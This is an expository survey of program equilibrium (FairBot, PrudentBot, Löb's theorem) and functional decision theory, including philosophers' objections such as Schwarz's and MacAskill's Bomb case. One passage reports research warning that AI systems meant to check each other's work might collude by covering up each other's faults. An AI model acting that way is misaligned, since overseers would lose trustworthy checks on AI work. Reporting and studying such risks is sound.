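FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, as Vladimir Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft. This is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it might seem that both would fail to find a proof and defect. The result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

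This is surprising because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for any statement S. According to Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements that it can already prove. For example, if mathematicians could prove within the system that the Riemann hypothesis is true if it is provable, they could also prove the hypothesis itself.

The theorem applies to FairBot as follows:

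1. Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate with FairBot if there is a proof of S.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove this fact about the code, so it proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves S.
5. Each copy of FairBot finds a proof of S and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the system avoids circular reasoning. It uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true", which logicians know how to construct. Suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove that if L is provable, S is true, and by checking the proof of L it can also prove that L is provable. Together these give a proof of S, and we are assuming that if S is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, S is true. This is L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and so S is true. Peano arithmetic can carry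 out this whole argument itself.

Neither copy has to cooperate without proof that the other will, but the result depends on which move needs a proof. By the same theorem, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against its own copy, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot.

Two versions of FairBot can cooperate even if their programs are not identical. Let A be the statement that the first version cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Each version cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so a proof of "A and B" would make both statements true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The versions can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

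FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, comparing such a program to a cold virus that "chooses" not to put you in hospital. You would not infect your friends to repay the virus. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For example, FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that the program will cooperate, but Peano arithmetic cannot rule out such a proof without assuming its own consistency.

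The table shows what each program on the left does against each opponent.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match program | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| FairBot | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that rewards a foolish trait. For example, an opponent could cooperate only with programs that would cooperate with one that always defects. Yudkowsky had earlier faced the same difficulty and ruled out problems that reward an agent for choosing alphabetically.

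Barasz and colleagues asked whether their theorems imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. They added that people's ability to read one another barely resembles this exchange of code, and that the results would not apply straightforwardly to governments and companies either. They also had no method for games with several reasonable outcomes, such as dividing a prize. Two programs can each prove that the other will accept a deal only if it is already settled which deal they are looking for.

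### Programs with limited time

FairBot as first described could not run on a real computer, because it might have to search through infinitely many proofs before it could defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. If k is very small, FairBot finds no proof and defects against its copy. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when k is very large. At first, all of them either expected the programs to search until they hit the limit and then defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

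Löb's original theorem does not settle this, because it guarantees that a proof exists but does not limit its length. Critch proved a version that accounts for length. Roughly, suppose a system can show, for every k, that if a statement about k has a proof within a certain length limit, then the statement is true. If the limit grows fast enough with k, the system can prove the statement for every k above some threshold. The limit has to grow because a proof about other proofs needs space to describe them, though this overhead should be modest for a well-designed proof checker. Above the threshold, two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate. So do any two programs, even if their code differs, that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation within a limit that allows enough extra length for the opponent's code.

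Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check results of this kind (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). They also studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information allowed more cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work might cooperate by covering up each other's faults.

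Randomness, like proof, can stop programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating its opponent. Each simulation above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that the method needs changes for three players. Each program would then have two others to simulate, and the number of simulations could grow faster than the random stops reduce it.

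Critch regards his result as a challenge to CDT. If two FairBots in separate rooms print their answers at the same moment, neither answer affects the other, so by causal reasoning each would do better to print "defect". But if one were going to defect, the other could not have found a proof that it would cooperate. For the same reason, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the programmer had an ordinary causal reason to write FairBot, because opponents read its code. She already accepts that a disposition can be useful to have even when acting on it would be irrational. FairBot's success shows that it is a good program to submit, but doesn't settle what an agent should do when she knows her opponent has already read her code and she is still deciding.

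### The formula for functional decision theory

FairBot follows a fixed rule for one kind of game. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a general theory for an agent who is still deciding. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The same function may also determine what a twin does or what a predictor expects.

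FDT needs to distinguish this kind of link from a coincidence. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Yudkowsky's two calculators are linked in this way, and would be even if they had no common history. If both also happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other, because one would still be pink if the other were green. FDT takes account of the link between their answers and ignores the match between their colours.

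The paper writes all three theories as instructions to choose the act a that makes an expected value as high as possible.

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P gives her probabilities, and G is a diagram of what depends on what. As in TDT, "do" means an intervention on a node of the diagram. Under EDT the agent treats her act as evidence. Under CDT she sets the node for her physical act, and under FDT she sets the node for the output of her decision function on input x.

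FDT's procedure follows TDT's. The agent draws a diagram, sets the node for her decision to each possible act in turn, works out what would follow for any copies and predictors, and performs the act with the best expected result. FDT differs in how she uses her observations. Under TDT she treats them as known facts, which is why she refuses to pay Omega after the coin has landed tails. Under FDT her diagram has a separate node for each observation she might make, and she uses what she has seen only to choose which node to set. In the formula, the observation x therefore appears only in the node's name. She does not discard the possibilities that x rules out, so she pays Omega, as she would under UDT.

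In that respect the theory is closer to UDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version is closer still, because in it the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation, as in Dai's 2010 correction. They use single acts in the paper because these are easier to explain, and they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. The main remaining difference from Dai's theory is the diagram, which replaces part of Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

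### What each theory recommends

The paper compares the theories on three standard problems. It applies EDT without the tickle defence.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take one box | take one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | do not smoke | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | refuse to pay | refuse to pay | pay |

In the smoking lesion problem, FDT recommends smoking for the same reason that TDT recommends chewing gum in Solomon's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on this case, which they call "badly confused", and advise philosophers to give it up. In a population where everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

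The hitchhiker problem separates FDT from both of its rivals. In the paper's version, the fare is $1,000, being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If he misjudges payers and refusers equally often, someone who would pay has a 1% chance of being left behind and a 99% chance of paying the fare, for an expected loss of $10,990. Someone who would refuse has a 99% chance of being left behind, for an expected loss of $990,000. A follower of FDT compares these two figures even at the cash machine, so she pays.

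A follower of FDT reasons the same way in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 in the first box when you see that both are full. Most people think that if you do see both boxes full, you should take everything, and CDT and EDT recommend the same. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000. If her decision function returned "take both" in this situation, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the second box empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000 and taking it is worth about $11,000.

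Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure, although many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that people have moral feelings about the driver but not about the predictor. Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000, and a follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the money. A follower of FDT needs neither measure. A causal decision theorist can give the same reply here as in the case of FairBot.

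In a stranger case that the paper uses against CDT, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. He predicts perfectly whether you will stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting wherever you go. Someone offers to sell you, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. If you let the coin choose the city, you have a 50% chance of surviving, and you value survival at $1,000,000. Under CDT you treat Death's location as independent of your choice. Whatever you believe about where he will be, one of the cities seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival without the coin, so the coin seems to be worth nothing, and you decline it and die.

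These comparisons all depend on the diagram, and FDT, like TDT, provides no general method for drawing it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, an earlier paper by Soares and another MIRI researcher, Benja Fallenstein, explores two approaches. The first is to draw the diagram directly. The diagram would have to show that an opponent runs the agent's algorithm even if the opponent's version is written in another programming language, or that the opponent copies the agent's move only 80% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein do not know how to derive such a diagram from a description of the world.

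Soares and Fallenstein's other approach uses proofs instead of a diagram. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one looks for a proof that some act would lead to it. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, she can't find a proof that either act leads to exploiting the copy. The next best outcome is mutual cooperation, and she can prove that cooperating leads to it, so she cooperates. But the method fails when she uses it to advise some other program. Suppose the program always picks "low". Peano arithmetic can prove that it never picks "medium", and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false assumption. The search may therefore find a proof that "medium" leads to the best outcome, even if "high" would really lead to it. They show that an agent who uses the method on her own decisions avoids this error. Even so, it works only where she can prove what the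 outcome of an act would be, which is rarely possible when there is any uncertainty.

### A blackmailer who predicts you

Yudkowsky had claimed that agents of this kind ignore blackmail, and the 2017 paper works through an example. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if published. She writes a program that, once started, will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program herself. She predicts her victims perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running.

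Under CDT and EDT you pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends you the letter. Under FDT you choose how your decision procedure responds to such a letter, and her prediction depends on that choice. If the procedure pays, she expects payment and starts the program, and you lose $1,000. You therefore refuse, because a blackmailer who predicts this perfectly never starts the program or sends the letter, and you lose nothing.

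The general argument is that a threat is worth making only if it might change what the target does. If the threatener knows that you will refuse, she gains nothing by threatening you, and carrying out the threat would only harm her. You protect yourself by being someone who would refuse, whether or not you say so. Ordinary precommitment can achieve the same thing if you arrange it before the threatener makes her prediction, but under FDT you don't have to arrange anything.

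The difficulty comes when the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly threatens a fraction e of the people who would refuse, and threatens a fraction 1 − e of the people who would pay. On average, a refuser loses e × $1,000,000 and a payer loses (1 − e) × $1,000.

| Error rate e | Average loss if you refuse | Average loss if you pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000.00 |
| 0.09% | $900 | $999.10 |
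| 0.11% | $1,100 | $998.90 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $990.00 |

Refusing is cheaper only if the error rate e is below about 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares get nearly the same threshold from a slightly different assumption, that the blackmailer threatens every payer. They accept that at an error rate of 0.09%, you should refuse even when you are holding the letter and know the blackmailer has made a mistake, although you will then lose $1,000,000. They also accept that you should pay when the error rate is above the threshold.

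The threshold is so low because the harm is a thousand times larger than the demand. If the demand is d and the harm is H, refusing is better when e is below d/(d + H). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an earlier version in which a researcher threatens an AI that trades on the stock market. He demands $100 million to stop a computer virus that would otherwise cost the AI $150 million. With those figures, the AI should refuse even if the researcher wrongly threatens refusers almost 40% of the time. FDT therefore favours refusing large demands backed by moderate harm, but paying small demands backed by enormous harm unless the threatener is extremely accurate.

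This gives a blackmailer a way round the argument. If she threatens 1% of refusers by mistake, she can still get payments of up to about $10,000 from people who follow FDT, because refusing would cost them more than that on average. She might even benefit from a policy of deliberately threatening some people she expects to refuse. The original argument assumes that the victim's policy is fixed and the blackmailer adjusts to it. If the blackmailer can fix her own policy, the victim may have to adjust instead, and the two may race to commit first.

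### A letter that proves you have no termites

In another case from the paper, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you will not pay. In the letter, she explains all this and makes no threat. The problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logicians' term for "one or the other but not both".

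Once you have the letter, paying would show that there are no termites and you lose only $1,000, while refusing would show that there are termites and you lose $1,000,000. Under EDT you therefore pay, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If you are someone who pays, you get the letter when your house is sound and lose $1,000 for nothing, whereas someone who refuses gets it only when they have termites, which they would have had anyway.

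In Soares and Fallenstein's version, a trading AI assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. If the AI refuses such letters, it loses $600,000 on average, all from the scandal. If it pays, it also loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases with no scandal, for an average loss of $100.2 million.

The tickle defence does not help here, because a follower of EDT can know her own desires perfectly and still find that, once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence of a sound house. Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, and neither thinks that her decision affects the termites, but their reasons differ. A follower of CDT thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and would have been $1,000 poorer, which implies that the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. A follower of FDT thinks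 that if her function had returned "pay", no letter would have come to an infested house.

Calling this blackmail is a little misleading, since the sender never makes anything bad happen. She profits only if she can predict who will pay for good news. A human con artist could not reliably do this to strangers, but someone with a copy of an AI's code might do it to the AI.

### Threats to people, and offers

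These cases give limited guidance about threats to people, because no human blackmailer can predict who will refuse with anything like 99.9% accuracy. Suppose a blackmailer threatens 60% of payers and 40% of refusers, with the same demand of $1,000 and harm of $1,000,000. Payers lose $600 on average and refusers lose $400,000, so FDT recommends paying. If he threatens everyone at the same rate, being willing to refuse gives no protection.

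People can still have good reasons to refuse, since a reputation for refusing can deter future threats from the same blackmailer or from others who may hear whether they paid. But a reputation works through ordinary causes, so a follower of CDT can value it too. The acausal argument adds a reason to refuse only when the threatener predicts the target's decision by some other means, such as a copy of the target's code or a very good model of how she thinks.

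The argument also assumes that the threatener cares about the cost of carrying out a threat. In the paper's example, the blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 herself if the victim refused, so she needs to be more than 99.9% sure of being paid before she starts the program. A threatener who could do the damage for $1 would need only about a 0.1% chance of payment, and one who enjoyed doing it would not need any chance of payment.

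A superintelligence might predict people far better than another person could. If so, it would have little reason to threaten people who would refuse whatever it did, which supports one of the objections to Roko's basilisk. But this does not prove that all such threats would fail. Roko imagined an enormous punishment for withholding a donation, and when the punishment is so much larger than the demand, even a tiny chance that the AI would punish refusers could outweigh the benefit of refusing. Roko's argument still gave a donor in 2010 no way to know how the AI would decide, and FDT does not provide one.

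FDT gives better guidance on telling threats from offers, a problem that LessWrong users raised in 2010 but did not solve. A follower of FDT pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer by the same calculation, without first deciding which is making a threat and which an offer. The driver rescues people he expects to pay, and the blackmailer leaves people alone if she expects them to refuse, so it is better to be someone who would pay him and refuse her.

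Under FDT, whether you should give in to a demand depends on how the other party would have treated you if he had expected you to refuse, and his words may not reveal this. Imagine two drivers who each tell you in the desert that you must promise $1,000 or stay there. The first leaves behind anyone he expects not to pay. The second gives a free lift to anyone he expects to refuse, and demands money only from people he expects to give in. You should pay the first and refuse the second, but the theory gives you no way to tell from the demand alone whether it is an offer or a threat.

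## Philosophers' objections to functional decision theory, 2018 to 2026

Functional decision theory (FDT) has far more followers on LessWrong than in philosophy departments, and the two groups already disagreed about Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31% favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and nearly half gave some other answer. In 2020, 39% favoured taking both and 31% favoured taking one. Among LessWrong users who answered a survey in the early 2010s, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. These surveys don't measure support for FDT, since followers of evidential decision theory also take one box.

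Philosophers who reject FDT mostly object that it recommends acts that are plainly bad for the person who performs them, and that it relies on suppositions nobody has defined. A June 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, still makes both objections.

### Refusing to pay one dollar

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. He recommended major revisions, mainly because he found the paper unclear and its criticisms of rival theories weak. In December 2018 he published his reasons, along with a separate case against the theory, in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

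Suppose you have done something that will ruin you if it comes out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never face anything similar again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that can matter to someone who has already received the demand, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

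The case requires a remarkably accurate predictor. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a follower of FDT refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average, but denies that this makes refusing rational. He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

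In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. A man who follows FDT therefore has children and is miserable, while one who follows CDT stays childless because he already exists whatever he decides.

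A commenter replied that such a family could never have started. The first ancestor to face the choice would have had no father who had faced it, so he would have had no reason to make himself miserable, and the line would have ended with him. Schwarz answered that he had not meant the match between father and son to be perfect, and that he saw no sense, even a statistical one, in which followers of FDT do better in this case.

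Schwarz accepts that people who refuse blackmailers and cooperate with their twins are often better off, but he would get these benefits by changing what an agent cares about. A proud man who would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit has an ordinary reason to refuse. In Schwarz's twin case, two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose each prisoner cares equally about both sentences. If the twin is silent, staying silent reduces the total from ten years to two, and if the twin confesses, the total is ten either way, so a follower of CDT with these concerns can stay silent.

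The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That may be true for people, but a MIRI employee pointed out in a later discussion that we will be able to put AIs in such situations.

### The bomb in the open box

William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, gave a more vivid version of the first complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a case he calls Bomb. You must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and put nothing in it if she predicted you would take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left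 a note saying she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later prediction.

FDT recommends taking Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. To measure the disagreement, suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion, and that the predictor simulated your response to exactly what you now see. A trillion trillion is 10²⁴.

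| | Expected loss, judged before the prediction | Loss, judged after you see the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × $1 billion = $0.000000000000001 | $1 billion |
| Take Right | $100 | $100 |

Both columns are correct. Before the prediction, taking Left is the better policy unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶, and anyone who could commit to it for free would. Once the bomb is in front of you, Left is worse by nearly a billion dollars. The two sides agree on the probabilities and payoffs but disagree about which column should guide the choice.

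MacAskill defends the second column with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this. Defenders of FDT rejected the principle because it also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should keep her money at the cash machine. MacAskill can accept that verdict, as causal decision theorists do.

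Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, defended the first column in comments on MacAskill's essay. He judges a policy by its prior probabilities, as in UDT. On this view, someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took a superb bet, lost, and now says that betting was irrational. The MIRI employee compared MacAskill's verdict to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But the gambler and the passenger can't change their minds after learning the result, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right.

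MacAskill objected that judging choices by prior probabilities gives absurd advice. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He says that, judging by your prior, you should still order avocado. Demski convincingly answers that the policy that does best by the prior is to order whichever you turn out to prefer, so you order hummus. Judging by the prior and using what you have learned lead to different choices only in special cases, such as when somebody has predicted how you would respond to learning it.

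Other commenters questioned the example. One suspected that it exploits our poor intuitions about tiny risks of horrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they take far larger risks whenever they cross a road. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Taking Left would still look odd, but no odder than paying the driver at the cash machine.

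Another reader noticed that MacAskill never specifies what the simulated version of you sees. If it sees an empty Left box, you can plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor leaves that box empty. If the predictor errs, you see the bomb, take Right and pay $100. An updateless agent would adopt this plan, so MacAskill's objection would no longer apply.

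If the simulation sees a bomb too, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A purely selfish person would then take Right, because a simulation loses nothing by its choice, while a real person who takes Left burns. Updateless decision theory can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is you. The commenter counted this against the theory as advice for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but saw no reason to build such values into an AI.

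### Who gets rich, and compared with whom

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case for FDT on the claim that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Causal decision theorists reply, as Joyce's character Rachel does, that the richer agents were merely offered better options.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that the two sides are imagining different experiments. A drug trial varies the treatment and holds fixed whatever the treatment can't influence. If you vary the act, you must hold the prediction fixed because the act can't influence it, so taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If you vary the decision theory a person uses, the prediction may change with it, and users of a one-boxing theory tend to get the million. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its justification is that the people who use it do well, and he counts Gauthier's theory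 as one.

In the experiment on theories, being offered better options is an effect of the treatment, so there is no reason to correct for it. The same experiment counts against EDT, whose followers take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and usually find one empty. Greene therefore thinks one-boxers can share the causal theorist's interest in causes but apply it to theories instead of acts.

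He uses an example from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, to defend judging rules by their results. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, so they should pick at random and will win half the time. Most people choose heads and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, whatever its rationale. Few would object in the coin game, where choosing heads does no harm, but following the successful rule in Bomb means burning.

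Schwarz would instead test agents by putting them directly into many decision problems, however those problems came about, and seeing who chooses better. Anyone who has already received a blackmailer's demand does better by paying, so selfish followers of CDT generally do better on this test. He concedes that he can't prove it is the right test.

MacAskill adds that no theory does best in every world. In a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, you would want your daughter to follow a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds as unfair tests, as Yudkowsky had excluded the case that rewards choosing alphabetically. But a causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is also unfair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box as well as on the agent's behaviour. Schwarz sees no neutral definition of fairness under which FDT always does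 best.

MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and agents separately, using CDT for both. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He thinks this keeps FDT's appeal while avoiding its verdict on Bomb. Demski replied with Yudkowsky's point that CDT would often recommend its own replacement. MacAskill expects the best procedure to install in an AI to be messier than CDT, EDT or FDT.

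Schwarz also gives an ethical argument against taking only one box. On many moral views, what you ought to do depends on all the facts, including those you don't know. If the money would go to a good cause, taking both boxes does more good whatever the opaque box holds, so you know that you ought to take both. Schwarz objects that one-boxing theories, including TDT, imply that a morally perfect agent is irrational for doing what she knows she ought to do. A one-boxer has to either deny that we should morally judge the act with the prediction held fixed, or accept that morality and rationality can conflict.

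### Death on Olympus

FDT reached a leading philosophy journal in May 2020, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. The paper presents new cases against both EDT and CDT. In the preprint, they had called the counterexamples to the two theories "fatal", but the word does not appear in the published abstract.

One case extends the story in which Death predicts where you will go. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. You value escaping Death at $1,000. If you die on Olympus, you first talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. These are your payoffs after subtracting the cost of the climb.

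| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing pays less than either of the other choices, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. Followers of CDT go to one of the cities, meet Death there and get nothing, while followers of FDT and EDT climb and get $500. The case is a stronger argument for FDT than Newcomb's problem because a follower of CDT can foresee that she will regret whichever city she picks, but it doesn't force her to abandon the theory. Schwarz had already written that he knew of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict.

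### Bad news and good news

Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, and critics could bring the same charge against anyone who takes one box. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that the charge is true of EDT but not of FDT. They split each state of the world into upstream factors K, which the act does not influence, and downstream factors C, which it does.

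EDT: Σ P(K | A) Σ P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

CDT: Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

Under EDT, an act can look better because it is evidence of a better K. FDT uses CDT's formula but counts as upstream only what doesn't depend on the output of the decision procedure, so an accurate prediction is downstream. The charge of news management therefore doesn't apply to a follower of FDT, who takes one box because she thinks her procedure influences the prediction, though a causal decision theorist can still call that bad metaphysics.

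Their test case has no predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever the light is red, he may pay $1 to rig it to be red in any later round too. The kidnappers erase his memory of each round after it ends. John knows that he always makes the same choice, and he now sees a red light.

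If he is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it. Red is then weaker evidence, so his estimate of the chance of torture falls to between 50% and 90%. Under EDT he pays because paying is evidence that torture is less likely, although it doesn't affect the coin. Under both CDT and FDT he keeps the dollar.

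The calculation depends on a disputed view about memory loss. Some philosophers hold that John learns only that he sees red at least once, in which case paying brings no good news. Isaacs and Levinstein don't endorse FDT, and refer to its flaws, "whatever they may be".

### Which processes run your algorithm?

The second objection concerns logical counterfactuals, which Yudkowsky and Soares left as an open problem. Schwarz argues that FDT fails if these work like false suppositions in a mathematical proof, from which anything follows. On that reading, if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He also asks whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may hold the outputs for all others fixed. If not, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different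 act in another problem.

Demski replied that CDT, too, takes causal structure as given and does not explain how an agent learns it. He also argued that causal theorists will themselves have to reason about false mathematics, because physics is mathematics. He withdrew that second argument after another commenter pointed out that a physical model has well-defined answers about what would happen if you changed its state.

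A predictor may also know nothing about how you reason. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and English people two, and that the predictor bases its prediction only on your nationality. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes. He thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts taking both boxes when the predictor relies on eye colour. This concession barely weakens FDT when you know your own nationality, because the predictor has then treated you like every other Scot whatever you choose, and even a follower of EDT takes both boxes.

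A predictor could check your passport, simulate your brain, or use one of many methods in between. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in a physical process could switch the right answer from taking two boxes to taking one. Several commenters replied that choices often switch abruptly. If one of two hotels slowly raises its price, for example, at some point you book the other.

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which processes run your algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" there, the two machines run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. In his view, there are only two physical processes and no further fact about which description is right. With enough freedom of interpretation,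 part of the American economy might count as running your decision procedure, and you would have to consider how your choice of boxes affected it.

One commenter replied that the calculators are plainly equivalent, and that the problem determines which interpretation matters. If a simulation of you answers in French, the predictor still fills the box according to whether it said "une boîte" or "deux boîtes". This reply works when somebody has deliberately built a simulation and uses its answer, but it helps less with a distant stranger who only thinks somewhat like you. Demski agreed that an adequate theory must not link your choice to the economy, and said that this requirement is one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

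Alexander Kocurek, a philosopher who supports CDT, has since argued in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that impossible suppositions are less of a problem than both sides believed. Kocurek points out that "my decision algorithm" can refer to different algorithms in different possible worlds, so you can suppose that your algorithm recommends one box by supposing that you had a different algorithm, which is possible. Schwarz had suggested something similar. This reading suits most people, since they don't know what algorithm they follow, and Kocurek thinks it is arguably enough to give FDT's usual answers.

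Functional decision theory raises a problem for an agent who is certain which function she runs and would remain certain whatever it returned. To consider a different choice, she has to suppose that this very function gives a different answer, which is impossible. Few humans are in that position, but an AI that can read its own source code may be, and MIRI developed the theory for such agents. Kocurek thinks even these agents could solve the problem by treating the impossible supposition as a change in what their terms mean and asking what would be true under the new meaning. He leaves open which changes of meaning are reasonable, and expects the answer to vary with context.

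## Trade and commitment between AIs that cannot communicate, 2016 to 2026

Philosophers usually test functional decision theory on one agent and one predictor. From 2016, a few researchers asked what acausal reasoning would mean for many agents that can never communicate, such as AIs built by civilisations in distant parts of the universe. If these agents reason alike, or can model one another accurately, they might cooperate. They might also manipulate one another, or ruin each other by committing to incompatible demands.

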